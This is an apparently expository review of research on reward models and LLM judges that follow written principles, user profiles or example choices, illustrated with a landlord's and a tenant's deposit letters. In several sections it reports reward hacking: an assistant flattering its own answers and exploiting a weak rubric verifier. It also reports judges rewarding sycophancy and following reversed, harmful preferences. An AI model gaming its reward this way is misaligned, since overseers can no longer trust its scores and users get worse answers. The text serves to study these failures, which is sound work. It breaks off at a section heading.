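Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persuasive deposit letter A beats the honest letter B by 1.2 on persuasiveness and 0.4 on concision, but loses by 2.5 on honesty. Honesty has the largest gap, so the label is B. If the example instead contains the opposite of the honesty principle, A wins by 2.5 and the label is A. The same two letters can carry either label depending on the principle included with them, so the reward model cannot learn the labels from a single general idea of quality.

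The rule can override a standpoint because it follows the principle with the clearest winner instead of weighing all of them. If "judge as the landlord would" appeared next to "be polite" and one letter was rude, politeness would probably decide the label, and the reward model would learn to disregard the landlord's standpoint in such cases.

During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model three principles for each request, drawn from a different list than the one used to train it. They drew the ethical principle more often for requests designed to provoke harm, and the principle of consistent reasoning more often for reasoning problems. The assistant soon learned to score well without improving, a problem known as reward hacking. It gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and added unnecessary lessons, such as another worked example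 after solving a mathematics problem.

The usual remedy for such habits is to collect new human comparisons and update the reward model, as the developers of the chatbot LLaMA-2-Chat did every week. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one new principle against each habit and gave it to the same reward model, with an effect they describe as marked. This is better evidence that the reward model follows principles than the MT-Bench score of Dromedary-2, the finished assistant, because only the principles had changed. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 with 31 principles and six worked examples, while LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.9 with more than 1.4 million human comparisons. But MT-Bench does not measure how well the reward model followed any particular principle, and the reinforcement learning also included bonuses for length and for multilingual responses.

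### How RewardAnything learns to rank

Yu and colleagues went further with RewardAnything, which scores a whole list of responses against a principle. They kept 50 of their 200 principles for testing and used the other 150 to build about 4,000 training examples. Each example contained a principle, a request, a list of responses and a ranking that several language models had agreed on.

They started from Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it by group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. For every example, the model writes 20 evaluations, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. If evaluation i earns reward rᵢ, the usual form of the method computes its advantage as

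$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{20})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{20})}$$

Training makes evaluations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier version.

The reward itself has two parts:

$$r = 0.15\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\, r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format part checks that the evaluation contains reasoning, can be read by software, covers the responses, and includes both scores and a ranking that agree with each other. The accuracy part compares the evaluation with the consensus. It penalises pairs in the wrong order, and the penalty grows with the difference in quality. If the consensus scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two responses incurs a larger penalty than swapping the bottom two. The accuracy part also rewards scores close to the consensus scores, a similar spread of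 scores, and agreement in ranking, measured by Kendall's tau and by whether the best responses are ranked highest.

Yu and colleagues tested the result on RABench, a benchmark they built from the 50 remaining principles. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Model | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
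| RewardAnything, without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught to imitate the training answers directly | 62.3% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by more than 10 points, almost to the level of GPT-4.1. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to copy the same answers, made it worse. The researchers think it memorised the examples instead of learning how to apply a principle. Writing out its reasoning added 8 points, so evaluating the responses before scoring them seems to help, even though a judge's explanation may leave out what influenced the verdict.

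### What RABench measures

To build RABench, Yu and colleagues paired their 50 test principles with requests from an older benchmark. Ten language models then wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Four stronger models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) independently scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm searched each judge's ranking for the longest sequence that enough of the four judges (for example, three) supported. It put that sequence first and added any remaining responses in the order one judge had given them, so parts of a "consensus" ranking may rest on a single model's opinion.

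Two people then checked every ranking, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 that both considered valid, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The two agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, so 0.57 is moderate.

The human check is useful but weaker than a human ranking, because the annotators only decided whether to accept an answer they were shown, and several orders might have seemed acceptable to them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped write the answers on which they were later tested. Gemini still scored low, but this overlap makes GPT-4.1's 0.6-point lead over RewardAnything hard to interpret.

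The version of RewardAnything that was never given a principle still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly. So on many pairs, the better response under the principle is also better in general, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it. The full version scored 14.5 points higher, and that gap is a better guide to what the principles add than its overall score, although the two versions were also trained differently.

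RABench has a further limitation as a test of changed judgment. Each principle comes with its own set of responses, so the benchmark does not show whether a model would rank the *same* responses differently under another principle. Yu and colleagues come nearer to this in an experiment with difficult pairs from RM-Bench, another benchmark. In these pairs, one response is correct and short while the other is wrong but long and well formatted. They held the pairs fixed and varied the principle:

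- With an instruction to consider only correctness, RewardAnything chose the correct response 82.5% of the time.
- With an instruction to put correctness first and use length to break ties, it did so 81.6% of the time.
- With an instruction to treat length and correctness as equally important, accuracy fell considerably.

The verdicts thus followed the stated priorities, at least in part. But a principle favoring "accurate and detailed" responses, with no rule for when the two conflicted, could do worse than the vague "good responses are preferred". Principles with explicit rules for settling the conflict did best. A developer who asks a language-model judge to consider both the tenant and the landlord should probably expect the same problem and state whose interests take priority when they conflict.

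Yu and colleagues do not establish how sensitive RewardAnything is to small changes in a principle's wording, so it is unclear how many of these changed verdicts are due to wording alone.

Their last experiment used RewardAnything to train another model. They wrote one long principle for an assistant that should refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that merely look dangerous, and offer kind alternatives when it refuses. They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, using this principle and 2,000 requests but no new preference data. For comparison, they trained a second copy with Skywork, a classical reward model that does well on safety. The copy trained with RewardAnything wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless requests, and more of its refusals offered alternatives. GPT-4.1 also preferred its writing on MT-Bench. The principle worked well enough to shape the model's behaviour,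 but it again described what responses should be like.

### Principles from the model and from human comments

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles for each request and then judges by them. In a preliminary test with general language models, principles that the models wrote for themselves barely improved their verdicts, but they helped more when the researchers kept only those that had led to the verdict recorded as correct. The researchers then trained DeepSeek-GRM to write useful principles without this filter.

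This makes a reward model better at predicting an existing preference, whereas a standpoint instruction is meant to make it adopt a different one. If the recorded verdicts came from tenants, the filter would discard principles that a landlord would endorse. Yu and colleagues similarly object that having a model pick the principle ignores the fact that different people can reasonably rank the same responses differently.

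Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, extracted principles from people's written comments on responses and turned them into yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. They then trained reward models to predict the answer for a given principle. Their test of this ability, PrincipleBench, has 487 samples and is smaller than RABench. The approach ties principles to things that people noticed for themselves, but principles such as accuracy and readability are still attributes of a text.

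### From attributes to standpoints

There is a reasonable case that reward models that follow principles about attributes will also follow a stated standpoint. A standpoint is given to the reward model as a sentence, like any other principle. RewardAnything handled 50 principles it had never seen, and a long safety principle unlike its training data. SALMON's reward model followed prohibitions that its developers wrote only after seeing the assistant misbehave. A model that has learned to put the instruction above its usual preferences might do the same when the instruction names a standpoint, such as a landlord's.

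The argument against expecting this training to carry over to standpoints is that judging from a standpoint requires more inference. A judge can apply "prefer the more concise letter" using only the two letters, but to apply "judge as the landlord would", it has to work out what the landlord wants, what the landlord knows about the damage, and how much a quick settlement is worth to someone with a flat to let. The 50 unseen principles do not test this ability, because they come from the same five categories of text quality as the 150 used in training.

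The source of the labels matters even more. Four language models can judge fairly reliably whether a letter is concise, and two people can check their judgments by reading it. But if the same models agree on what a landlord would prefer, they may only share a stereotype of landlords, and two annotators who have never rented out a flat might approve the ranking because they share it too. RABench's method would then give a high score to a judge that reorders responses to fit the stereotype rather than landlords' actual preferences.

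Testing whether a trained reward model can judge from a stated standpoint requires pairs of responses on which people with different standpoints disagree. The EvalueSteer benchmark provides such pairs, but the users it describes to the reward model are constructed, and it does not include real people's judgments.

### Winning by the rubric

Even a reward model that follows its instructions correctly can train a worse assistant if the instructions are incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric. A language model acting as verifier decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share that it met:

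$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad g_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if criterion } k \text{ is met} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this reward, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. They checked the verifiers against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three frontier models not used in the training.

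The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, made many mistakes that the assistant learned to exploit. Among the criteria that this verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak verifier often gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a claim that the response only implied.

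The strong verifier did not solve the problem. The three frontier models compared the trained assistant's medical answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. If both figures cover the same questions, the verdict reversed on at least 64% of them.

In ratings made without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7, the trained assistant gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it might go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this imbalance as a likely but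 unproven cause, since they did not train with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once.

These results show that strong judges can reverse their choice between the same two responses when their instructions change. They also show how a standpoint written as a checklist could fail. For example, a landlord's rubric might reward a letter for mentioning the damage, proposing a repair date and thanking the landlord. An assistant trained on this rubric would learn to include all three, along with anything else the rubric might credit, and the letter might become too long for a real landlord to finish.

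### Rewards with weights that can be edited

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, keep the criteria separate so that a developer can see and change how much each one counts. They started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document about how Claude should behave. With the help of Claude Opus 4.7, they turned it into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, and used the 89 that mattered for their experiments. If s is a response's score on an item, the reward is a weighted sum:

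$$R(q, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{89} \beta_k\, s_k(q, y)$$

To set the initial weights β, they asked a language model to rank responses according to the constitution and found the weights that best reproduced its rankings. They did this separately for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. They then changed chosen weights by hand, picked the response to each request that scored highest under the new reward, and trained the model to imitate those responses.

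The edits mostly had the intended effects. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount moved all three models' answers to the right, including on political topics absent from training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but emphasizing helpfulness more moved some models' answers to the left.

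Separate weights also revealed an unintended preference for sycophancy, which in this experiment means rating a poem or a solution higher because the user likes it. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. When Gaebler and colleagues replaced the reward with a penalty, the models' ratings depended much less on what the user had said. A classical reward model could have the same tendency without anyone noticing. An unconditioned judge with this flaw would be a misleading baseline because it would already lean towards the user's standpoint.

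In principle, a developer could use such weights to describe a standpoint, fitting one set to tenants' rankings and another to landlords'. Comparing the two sets would show which qualities each group cares about more. But the weights can express only what the items measure. In another experiment, the researchers added gender bias to the training labels for job recommendations. Classical reward models passed the bias on to the assistants, while the rubric-based reward mostly did not. Its item on discrimination recorded whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but not which gender benefited, so the reward could hardly learn to prefer stereotypes.

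The same limit would apply to a landlord, because a rubric that measures only whether a letter is fair, clear and honest doesn't measure which party it favours. Gaebler and colleagues had separate items for liberal and conservative arguments, and the deposit letters would likewise need one item for protecting the tenant's money and another for protecting the landlord's.

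## Benchmarks with constructed users

To score a judge's verdicts under a standpoint, researchers need to know which response the holder of that standpoint would choose, and why. Records of real choices seldom contain the reason, so some researchers construct the user. They decide what the user values and write two responses that differ in that respect, so they know which one the user would choose. RABench does this with principles about the text, and EvalueSteer does it with people's values. No real person makes the choice, so a high score shows only that a judge follows the description.

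### How EvalueSteer builds its users

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. Ten of the survey's questions place a person on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival", which puts economic and physical security first, to "self-expression", which puts quality of life first. From about 94,000 respondents, the researchers picked 18 who covered all four combinations and whose answers varied a lot. They rewrote each person's answers as roughly 200 plain statements, such as "God is not important in my life".

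They then paired each of the 18 sets of values with all 16 combinations of four style preferences (long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold), which made 288 users. The benchmark therefore tests instructions about a standpoint (the values) together with instructions about attributes of the text (the styles).

The 24 questions came from people's real conversations with chatbots. One is "Should I believe in God?". GPT-4o wrote two answers to each, leaning in opposite directions without mentioning the survey, and then rewrote both answers in the two versions of each style. Every question therefore has four texts for each style quality, and four texts form six pairs:

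$$288 \text{ users} \times 24 \text{ questions} \times 4 \text{ qualities} \times 6 \text{ pairs} = 165{,}888$$

The answers lean in different directions in four of the six pairs and differ only in style in the other two. Three annotators checked 200 of the texts and found nearly all acceptable. The total is large, but it comes from 24 questions and 384 texts.

Six models judged the pairs: four language-model judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two classical reward models from the Skywork family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The prompt included either no information about the user, only the user's values, only the user's styles, or both. Prompts with both came in three versions, which prioritized values, prioritized styles or set no priority. The language-model judges also repeated the five conditions that included user information,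 reasoning step by step before the verdict, for a total of eleven conditions.

The answer key is based on the assumption that people prefer the response closest to their own survey answer. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences depend on context and sometimes contradict stated values. A religious person who asks a chatbot about abortion may want the arguments on both sides, but a judge that chose the more neutral answer would be scored as wrong.

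### Accuracy with none, all or part of the profile

A judge given no information about the user gives the same verdict for all 288 users, so it should be right about half the time. The best model scored 42% without user information and about 75% with the full profile in its prompt. The two Skywork models reached only 56% to 63% with the full profile. Supplying only the values or only the styles raised accuracy by about 12 points on average across the models.

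When the prompt contained only the preferences that mattered for the pair, accuracy exceeded 99%. This figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly in this setting. The remaining pairs therefore have an answer that a capable judge can find, but the filter also removed the cases in which a short description fails. As a result, the gap of about 25 points probably overstates how much a longer profile reduces accuracy.

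The length of the profile is still a likely cause of many errors, since the right choice between two responses may depend on one statement out of 200. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 2 to 4 points for Qwen when the prompt included values. It did not help Llama, or Gemini, whose output the researchers had capped at 800 tokens. In one case, GPT-4.1-Mini without reasoning chose a response favourable to faith for a user whose profile said God was unimportant to them. With reasoning, it picked out that statement and chose the response that gave secular alternatives.

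Real respondents also contradict themselves. One user agrees that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples but would not like homosexuals as neighbours. The same user trusts people of other religions but does not want them next door. A judge that reads the full profile has to weigh these conflicting statements, while the short version includes only the statement that the answer key uses. Some of the errors may therefore come from reasonable disagreement about what the user would want rather than from a failure to find the relevant statement.

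### What the judges prefer without a profile

The condition with no profile shows how a judge leans by default. Ghate and colleagues found that the models mostly shared a preference for responses that treat God as unimportant, express little national pride, oppose greater respect for authority, and rank quality of life above economic security. Their preferences differed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

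Without user profiles, the models leaned overall towards secular and self-expression values. Only 29% of the survey's respondents fall in that group, while 41% hold the opposite combination of traditional and survival values. This leaning alone makes an unconditioned judge a poor substitute for a neutral one. But when the judges were given users' profiles, they were only 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones.

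The models mostly preferred long, formal and difficult texts too. The long versions averaged 218 words and the short ones 49. But Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly preferred the short ones, so a developer cannot assume that every judge prefers the same style by default.

These leanings affect which users a test should include. Most of these judges already agree with a secular user who likes long answers, so a judge could score well for that user without using the profile. Only users whose preferences oppose the judge's default can show that the profile changed the verdict.

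### When style and values conflict

In some pairs, one response matches the user's values in a style the user dislikes, and the other has the preferred style but fits the values less well. When the prompt gave both kinds of preference without saying which took priority, the six models chose the response with the preferred style about two-thirds of the time, an average of 32.83 percentage points more often than the response that better matched the values. The gap was significant for every model and reached 46.6 points for Skywork's Qwen-based model.

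The length of the profile cannot fully explain why the models favoured style over values. The prompt contained about 200 value statements and only four about style, which may have made the style statements easier to find. But when Ghate and colleagues cut the value statements to four, at least one of them relevant to the question, the models still favoured style.

Another possible explanation is how the researchers made the texts. Their prompts asked GPT-4o for "maximum contrast" in style, so a warm text is extremely warm and a cold one reads like an official notice. The difference in values is often much smaller. On abortion, for example, the response that fits a user's values less well may just be more neutral. For the secular user who asks about God, both responses describe belief as a personal matter and differ mainly in how much they say about the benefits of faith. If two responses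 said nearly the same thing, a person with preferences about both style and values might also choose the one with the right style.

The 33-point gap suggests that judges tend to favor style over values when the prompt doesn't say which matters more and the difference in style is easier to see. It does not prove that they do so in general. If a developer describes a landlord who wants fair deductions and likes friendly letters, the judge may pick the friendlier letter and overlook the deductions. The verdict would change with the description, but only because of the landlord's preference for friendly letters.

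The EvalueSteer results suggest that judges can apply a short, relevant preference, but when it is part of a longer description, they often miss it or give it the wrong weight and rely on surface features instead. The results are weaker evidence about current frontier models, which may handle long profiles much better.

### A user's history in place of a profile

Developers seldom have 200 survey answers about a user and are more likely to have the user's past messages. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about arts, lifestyle and society. An existing dataset supplied a few criteria for what each asker wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one response to meet these criteria and another to avoid them.

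Without the criteria or the history, the best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose the intended response for at most 75.94% of the pairs in any subject. This figure isn't comparable to EvalueSteer's 75%, because here the judge knew nothing about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria overlap with general good sense. For example, one asker's criteria included communicating with a supervisor, which most people would recommend anyway. Human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

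Given the true criteria and the history, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 97.8% to 99.1% of pairs. It had written the responses from those same criteria, so a high score was again likely. When Ma and colleagues put up to ten of the user's earlier posts directly into the prompt, the average accuracy of the general reward models fell below what they achieved with no user information. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the posts into a short list of criteria, and gave the reward models that list instead. Accuracy recovered and often passed the level without user information, but it stayed well below the level with the true criteria.

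This fits the EvalueSteer results. Judges do better when the relevant facts about the user have already been selected for them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a related method that turns a user's past interactions into a written persona for the judge to read.

### Reward models that learn from example choices

Past posts reveal a user's interests but not which of two responses the user would choose. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, gave a reward model examples of such choices and no description at all. In their in-context reward model, the prompt begins with up to 64 comparisons, each made up of a request, a chosen response and a rejected one. The new request and a response to it follow. The model writes no evaluation. It returns a utility score u for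 the response, which depends on the set of examples C as well as on the text:

$$P(A \succ B \mid q, C) = \sigma\big(u(q,A,C) - u(q,B,C)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the examples as an additional input, so they can change the scores just as a written principle can.

The model also returns a second number, which represents how much evidence it has. Together the two numbers define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of the probability is. Training pushes the probability of the recorded winner up, but a penalty pulls the curve back towards a flat one, on which every probability is equally plausible. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so it is strongest when there are few. For a single training pair, the probability that minimises the loss is

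$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues chose, this is 0.92 for one example and 0.99 for 16. There is therefore never an incentive for the model to become certain, and there is less incentive for it to be confident when it has seen only one choice.

Reward models need training to benefit from examples given in context. On RM-Bench, the in-context model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. When Hong and colleagues gave the same examples to two classical reward models without further training, their accuracy fell, in one case from 70.2% to 67.8%. But the in-context model needed 64 examples to do about as well as a classical reward model did with none.

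Reversing the labels creates a simple constructed user who prefers whatever the original annotators rejected. On tests of safety and helpfulness, the in-context model followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of pairs, even when this meant choosing the more harmful or dishonest response. Developers who let users supply examples would therefore need separate safeguards.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks that a model can judge from a stated standpoint, because the model can detect that the labels are reversed and invert its usual choice. Inverting a tenant's choices would not produce a landlord's, since the two agree about many letters.

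### Calibrated steerability

A finer test reverses only some of the examples. If a share r of them is reversed, a calibrated model should follow the reversed preference on a share r of new pairs. Hong and colleagues tried 11 values of r, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and averaged the error:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r} \left|\hat{p}_{\text{flip}}(r) - r\right|$$

Here p̂ is the share of new verdicts that follow the reversed preference, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. If 30% of the examples are reversed and 40% of the verdicts follow the reversed preference, the error at that point is 0.1. The scores of some simple strategies, calculated from the formula, help put the results in context.

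| Strategy or model | ECE |
|---|---|
| Matches the share exactly | 0 |
| In-context reward model, 64 examples | 0.076 |
| In-context reward model, 8 examples | 0.099 |
| Always follows the majority of the examples | 0.18 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.27 |
| Ignores the examples and keeps the original preference | 0.50 |

The examples came from a dataset about safe and harmful responses, while the test pairs came from *princi/pal*, a game in which players raise a virtual pet by advising it on moral dilemmas. These range from whether to pick up litter to whether to lie in court for a friend who claims to be falsely accused. The preference therefore had to carry over to a different kind of material. The in-context model was better calibrated than a Qwen3-4B language-model judge at every number of examples tested.

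The penalty accounts for much of this calibration. In a separate test on safety data with 32 examples, the error was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.25 without it, which is close to the error from tossing a coin.

A low error does not show that the model changed the right verdicts, because reversing a random 30% of its choices would score as well as reversing the correct 30%. Developers also may not want a judge to match the share of reversed examples. If those examples are one landlord's careless mistakes rather than real disagreement between people, a faithful judge should ignore them and follow the majority of examples, which would give it a worse ECE.

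### Showing a standpoint or stating it

A stated standpoint is short, and anyone can read and correct it, but the judge may fill in the missing details with a stereotype. Examples avoid this if people who actually hold the standpoint made the choices in them. Examples can also convey preferences that people would find hard to put into words.

But examples do not specify the reason for a choice. If a landlord picks the more honest letter in every example, the choices fit both the landlord's standpoint and a preference for honesty. To separate the two, the developer has to include pairs where they lead to different choices, such as the one with the true complaint about damp, whereas a written instruction can state the difference in a sentence.

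No experiment described here directly compares descriptions with examples. EvalueSteer used only descriptions, and Hong and colleagues used only examples. Their model also learned from general preference data, so its ability to infer the direction of a preference from examples may not extend to a standpoint as specific as a landlord's.

The methods can be combined. *P-GenRM* (2026) includes a judging prompt with both the user's self-description and responses the user preferred in the past. A developer who has a few dozen choices made by real landlords could also use most of them to write a short statement of what landlords want, correct it by hand, and check the judge's verdicts against the remaining choices.

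## Judges compared with the people they are asked to represent

Testing whether a judge matches real people requires choices made by people who hold the standpoint, rather than by constructed users. Most studies of this kind describe people to the judge by demographic traits such as age, race or education. These descriptions slightly improve judges' predictions of individuals' preferences, but for some groups they make the judge's ratings less like the group's own.

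### How much a description reveals

A description can help a judge only if it predicts the person's judgments. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well it does so in ten datasets where people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They fitted a regression to the ratings:

$$y_{ij} = \boldsymbol{\beta}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

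Here y is the rating that person j gave to text i, **x** holds the facts known about the person, u is the effect of the text itself, and ε is whatever neither explains. The share of variance that the person's traits explain is then

$$R^2_{\text{persona}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\boldsymbol{\beta}\cdot\mathbf{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(\boldsymbol{\beta}\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

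Raters' traits explained less than 5% of the variance in ratings in seven of the ten datasets and between 9% and 11% in the other three. In ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, the rater's traits explained 3% of the variance and the comment itself explained 29%, leaving 68% unexplained. By contrast, traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

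The regression adds up the effect of each trait separately, so it would miss a case where age matters only for slang. A language model might capture such combinations, which is why Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline. But when they added descriptions to the prompts of six large models, the gains were small and uneven. GPT-4 predicted judgments of irony slightly better and judgments of toxicity slightly worse.

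The models did much better when the description was informative. On a set of survey questions, their predictions were more accurate when the traits correlated more strongly with the answers. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of the variance that a regression fitted to the real answers could explain. The weak results on rating tasks are therefore probably due more to the descriptions than to the models' ability to use them. Being a landlord should predict a choice between two deposit letters better than being 45 does, because a landlord has money at stake. None of the ten datasets includes a stake of that kind.

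### Predicting one person's choice

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave four judges a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person had preferred. They also asked each judge for its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted 80 or more as high. The table gives the results for GPT-4, the best of the four. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge had to predict | Agreement overall | Cases with high certainty | Agreement on those |
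|---|---|---|---|
| Which text fits a Reddit user's traits | 94.6% | 46% | 94% |
| Which chatbot response a user preferred (PRISM) | 72.8% | 12% | about 90% |
| Which answer a person gave to an opinion survey (OpinionQA) | 63.5% | 16% | 80% |
| Which reaction to a news story a person wrote | 59.1% | under 1% | 4 of 4 cases |

Dong and colleagues regard the Reddit task as closer to reading comprehension, since one text usually states the trait outright. On the other three tasks, agreement reached 80% only on the small share of cases where the judge was certain. Weaker judges could not identify those cases. GPT-3.5, for example, was no more accurate on OpinionQA when it was certain than when it was not.

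Even the 90% on PRISM may have little to do with the descriptions. PRISM collects ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and one response is often better for almost anyone. When the researchers cut the description down to the person's religion, GPT-4 was highly certain in 92 cases, down from 120, and was right in 88% of those 92. A comparison with a judge given no description would show what the description adds. *P-GenRM* makes this comparison for OpenAI's o3 on the same dataset. Accuracy rose consistently when the prompt contained the user's own account of what they wanted from a chatbot, which is more relevant than their religion.

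People do about as well as GPT-4 at this task. Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the OpinionQA cases to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three workers on each. The workers were right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%. On the cases where each was certain, GPT-4 scored 79% and the workers 71%, but each figure is based on fewer than 50 cases. The low overall scores seem to reflect how little the descriptions reveal, since the workers did little better despite their experience with other people.

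Newer judges also give too much weight to what they know about the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts about 47 real users from their chatbot conversations and asked three annotators whether each fact should affect the response to a new request. The annotators each marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked between 40% and 60%. One smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. A judge with the same bias might choose a deposit letter partly on the basis of the landlord's hobbies.

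The annotators then compared responses written with the relevant facts against generic ones. They rated 54.6% of the personalised responses as no better than the generic ones, and all five models gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Some open models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned the user's traits, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such responses lower and the annotators' ratings barely changed. The best judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37. That is low, but the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33, and all three annotators were guessing the preferences of users who had not been consulted.

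### Judging as a member of a group

A group's average judgment should be easier to predict than an individual's, because individual quirks cancel out. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether naming a group brings a judge's ratings closer to that group's own. They used 7,210 texts that people had rated on five-point scales: tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness, and workplace emails for politeness. The 971 annotators had reported their gender, age, race and education, and each text had about six ratings.

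The judges were 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other twelve were instruction-tuned, or trained further to answer requests. Each judge rated every text without a profile and again with a line such as "you are White" or one combining two traits. The researchers ended the prompt just before the answer and recorded the probability the model gave to each option from A to E (for example, from not offensive at all to very offensive).

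This gives a distribution p for the judge, to compare with the distribution q of the group's ratings. The earth mover's distance between them is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. On a scale with K = 5 points, one can calculate it from running totals:

$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j - \sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

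Occhipinti and colleagues turned this distance into a similarity score, and then measured how much the profile changed it:

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}, \qquad \Delta s = s(p_{\text{profile}},q) - s(p_{\text{no profile}},q)$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the judge and the group put everything at opposite ends of the scale. A positive Δs means the profile brought the judge closer to the group.

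One example is a comment complaining about old politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men, four women and Llama 3.1 70B rated how offensive it was.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
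| Llama as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the man's profile, Llama's running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The differences add up to 0.35, so s is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Without a profile, the differences add up to 0.97 and s is 0.76, so the profile raised s by about 0.15.

The woman's profile also improved the match, from 0.638 to 0.675. But if the five options are scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the women's mean rating was 0.375, and the profile lowered Llama's mean from 0.62 to 0.05. Llama's ratings went from much too severe to much too lenient, but Δs was still positive. The men's mean was also 0.375, so a test that compared only means would have found no difference between the two groups to reproduce.

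### Whose ratings the judges match by default

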